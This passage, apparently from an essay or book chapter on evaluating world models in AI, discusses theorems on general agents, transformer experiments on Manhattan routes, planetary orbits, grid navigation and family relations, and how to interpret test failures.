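Both theorems assume that the agent does well across a range of goals or alterations, but a test can only sample that range. In the first theorem, the range is infinite because q can take any value between 0 and 1. In the second, it is finite for any given goal length, but enormous. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives formulas for its size. In a world with four states and two actions, there are roughly 2 to the power 65,536 goals with at most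 two steps, a number with almost 20,000 digits.

Cifuentes proves that goals offering only two alternative sequences are enough to recover the transition probabilities. For two-step goals in the same small world, that restriction reduces the number of goals to roughly four billion. The proof by Richens and colleagues uses even fewer, about n goals for any one transition, so a tester could give an agent all of them. But the agent could have stored the answers, and passing would show only that its choices contain information about that transition.

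The theorem's conditions may be stricter than necessary in practice. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Cifuentes also extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided that their success rate is always more than half the best possible rate. Otherwise an agent could choose between the two alternatives by coin toss, and we could learn nothing from its choices. The extension covers environments that the agent can't fully observe, but the goals still refer to hidden states, so an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an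 agent could act optimally without knowing the underlying world.

Even an unlimited test would not show how the agent stores what it knows. The theorems are about the information in the agent's choices, so a gigantic table with the right choice for every goal and alteration would satisfy them. This objection matters less as the range of goals and alterations grows, since no real system has room for such a table, but it matters a great deal in a test with a few hundred questions.

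### Accurate predictions without the true rule

Two studies led by Keyon Vafa show that a model can predict accurately without having learned the rule that generated its data. In the first, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan, based on records of taxi rides. Given new pairs of start and end points, the transformers produced a valid route 96% to 99% of the time. The one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route in 97% of cases.

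The researchers then added detours, as Tolman and Honzik had done with rats. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table gives the percentage of routes that were still valid:

| Trained on | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
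| Shortest routes with varied street lengths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The drop from 99% to 69% implies that nearly every route with a detour failed. The shortest routes in training averaged about 40 symbols, so with detours at 1% of turns, only about a third of routes of that length would contain any.

Almost every turn the networks predicted was legal, but this is weaker evidence of an underlying model than it seems. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions.

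The researchers checked whether a network allowed the same continuations after two different routes that reached the same intersection and had the same destination. The networks trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and 0.05 out of 1, and even the one trained on random walks scored only 0.50. Drawing the map implied by that network's routes required streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. A map drawn from true routes with errors added at the same rate was much more accurate, so occasional errors can't explain the result.

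The networks trained on shortest routes clearly couldn't use a map to recover from a detour. The random-walk network succeeded, but it is less clear that a better map was the reason, because its training was full of wandering routes and a detour was much less unusual for it. But it also did far better at telling different locations apart, which suggests that varied training gave it more than practice with detours.

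*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) describes small transformers trained on grids of 16 places with random names. In the network trained on random walks, erasing the internal record of past directions from the eighth of 12 layers onwards did not affect its ability to complete loops. It had evidently converted the directions into a position by then. Networks trained to find shortest paths needed the directions in every layer. One of them was perfect on its training task but solved only 3.6% of edge-to-edge routes on a slightly larger grid.

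#### Planets again

In the second study, on planetary orbits, a transformer predicted positions almost perfectly but implied a different law of force for each of five samples. Three of the five formulas left out distance. Vafa and colleagues ran the same search for a formula on a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and it found Newton's law every time, so the search did not cause the failure.

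The transformer's failure to compute gravity may have been partly due to how it received its data. Liu and colleagues point out that each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring symbols meant neighbouring places. The network had learned their order only roughly, and it couldn't compute gravity without good distances. When Liu and colleagues gave their own network continuous coordinates and a context of two positions, its internal activity matched the true forces almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). With a context of 100 positions, it matched the forces less well (about 0.9) but matched the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly.

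The network that fitted ellipses also made better long-range forecasts, because it was less sensitive to noise. Among these networks, an excellent long-range forecast is therefore evidence against Newton's law as the underlying model. A tester could distinguish the two kinds of network by giving the planet a sudden push. A network that calculates forces from the last two positions should soon follow the new orbit, while one that fits an ellipse to 100 positions would be misled by the positions before the push. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they did not run this test.

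The ellipse is a model of a kind, since it compresses many positions into a few numbers. The orbit study also tested networks on the board game Othello, and they too learned a partial model. Networks trained on lists of moves often reconstructed the board wrongly, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the real one, so they had learned enough of the board to continue the game. Zhu notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment. This one left out little that mattered for predicting legal moves, but it left out information needed to tell which player has more pieces.

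### Whether joined links count as a model

All these networks were small and narrowly trained. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, looked inside 11 open language models to see how they infer a relationship that the prompt doesn't state. In a typical prompt, Alice has a daughter, Beth, who has a daughter, Carol, and the model has to work out how Carol is related to Alice. Other prompts used, for example, orderings by age or biological networks in which one thing promotes or inhibits another.

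Models with more than about ten billion parameters answered most of these questions reliably. They did so even when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so they were not relying on associations with particular names.

The researchers considered two ways a model might do this. It could work out each person's place in the whole family while reading and look up the places later. Or it could store each stated link separately and join the links when asked the question. To find out which the model did, they combined internal states from two prompts. The first was the one above, and in the second, Beth is Alice's mother, which makes Carol Alice's sister. They kept the first prompt's record of Alice and Beth but took the record of Beth and Carol from the second prompt.

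The model should now treat Carol as Alice's sister if her record contained her place in the whole family, but still as Alice's granddaughter if it contained only her link to Beth. The models mostly answered "granddaughter", so they had joined the links after the question. Some answers, especially with family trees, moved towards "sister", so some information about the whole family must have been present too.

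In another experiment, Qin and colleagues edited a few stored values so that a model still named Beth as Alice's daughter but named somebody else as Beth's mother. No single family tree fits both answers, so the edited model probably doesn't read everything from one tree. The contradiction doesn't rule out an intact tree inside the model, though, because the edit changed only one of two separate stores, one for finding a person's role from a name and one for finding the name from a role. An atlas with an altered index would also contradict itself, even though its maps were unchanged.

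A world model, as used here, must let the system derive outcomes it has not observed, and joined links seem enough for that. The rule chain for the switch box is a list of links that can be used without drawing the whole box. The full transition model from research on rats also stores single steps and chains them at the moment of choice. A single map may be faster or more consistent, but it isn't necessary.

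A causal link has a direction. If the lamp makes the fan spin, spinning the fan by hand should not light the lamp. The experiments test whether a model can follow stated relationships in either direction, but not whether it can predict the effect of an intervention like this. They also put every link in the prompt. They therefore show that language models can derive new facts from links, which a cue-follower that stores only whole cases can't do, but they are much weaker evidence that the models' knowledge from training contains causal rules. A direct extension would state the rules of the switch box, change the rule linking the lamp and the fan, and ask what happens when someone spins the fan by hand.

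### What a failure can mean

Researchers distinguish a system's *competence*, meaning what it knows or can work out, from its *performance* on a given test. A failed test is direct evidence only about performance. Suppose, in another invented test, that limited memory makes a system with a world model fail 60% of the time, while a cue-follower fails 95% of the time. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.95, or about 0.63, so it only slightly lowers the odds that the system has a world model. A success has a ratio of 0.40 / 0.05, or 8, and raises those odds eightfold. If removing the memory limit cuts the first system's failure rate to 10% and the cue-follower's stays at 95%, a failure becomes much stronger evidence against a world model, with a ratio of about 0.11.

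To find the cause of a failure, the tester can remove one limit at a time while withholding the answer. To test whether memory is the limit, the tester can let the system keep more of its earlier reasoning and observations, as the better of GPT-6 Astra's two harnesses did. To test exploration, the tester can give the failing system the observations that a successful system collected. If it then predicts correctly, the system could use the evidence but hadn't found it. If it still fails, better exploration alone would not have helped.

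A test needs to check that the system understood the instructions, although the dispute over letter-string puzzles shows that a system can pass this check and still fail on a step unrelated to the rule. Richens and colleagues also note that an agent may have learned a world model but act badly because it makes mistakes in planning, so their method could miss the world model. Asking for the next outcome instead of a whole sequence of actions would reduce that problem.

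The help given in a test must not allow a system to pass without an underlying model. If the observations include the outcome to be predicted, the cue-follower also passes, and the likelihood ratio for a success falls back towards 1.

A system may also fail because it has too little information. The random-walk network of Baumgartner and colleagues predicted a valid next step every time after two or three steps, when it tended strongly to go back the way it had come. Its accuracy fell to 71% after about 11 steps and recovered to over 96% beyond 30, when it had seen enough of the grid to use a map. A tester who used only very short walks would have mistaken the habit of turning back for knowledge of the grid, and one who used only 11-step walks might have concluded that the network couldn't build a map.

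When a system gives the old table's answer, it may not have learned the new rule, or it may have learned the rule but let the default override it. In the six-option test, a simple way to check is to ask for a second choice. A pure cue-follower has no basis for choosing among the remaining five options, so its second choice should be right about one time in five. If the second choice is right much more often, the system has learned something about the new rule that doesn't show in its first answers.
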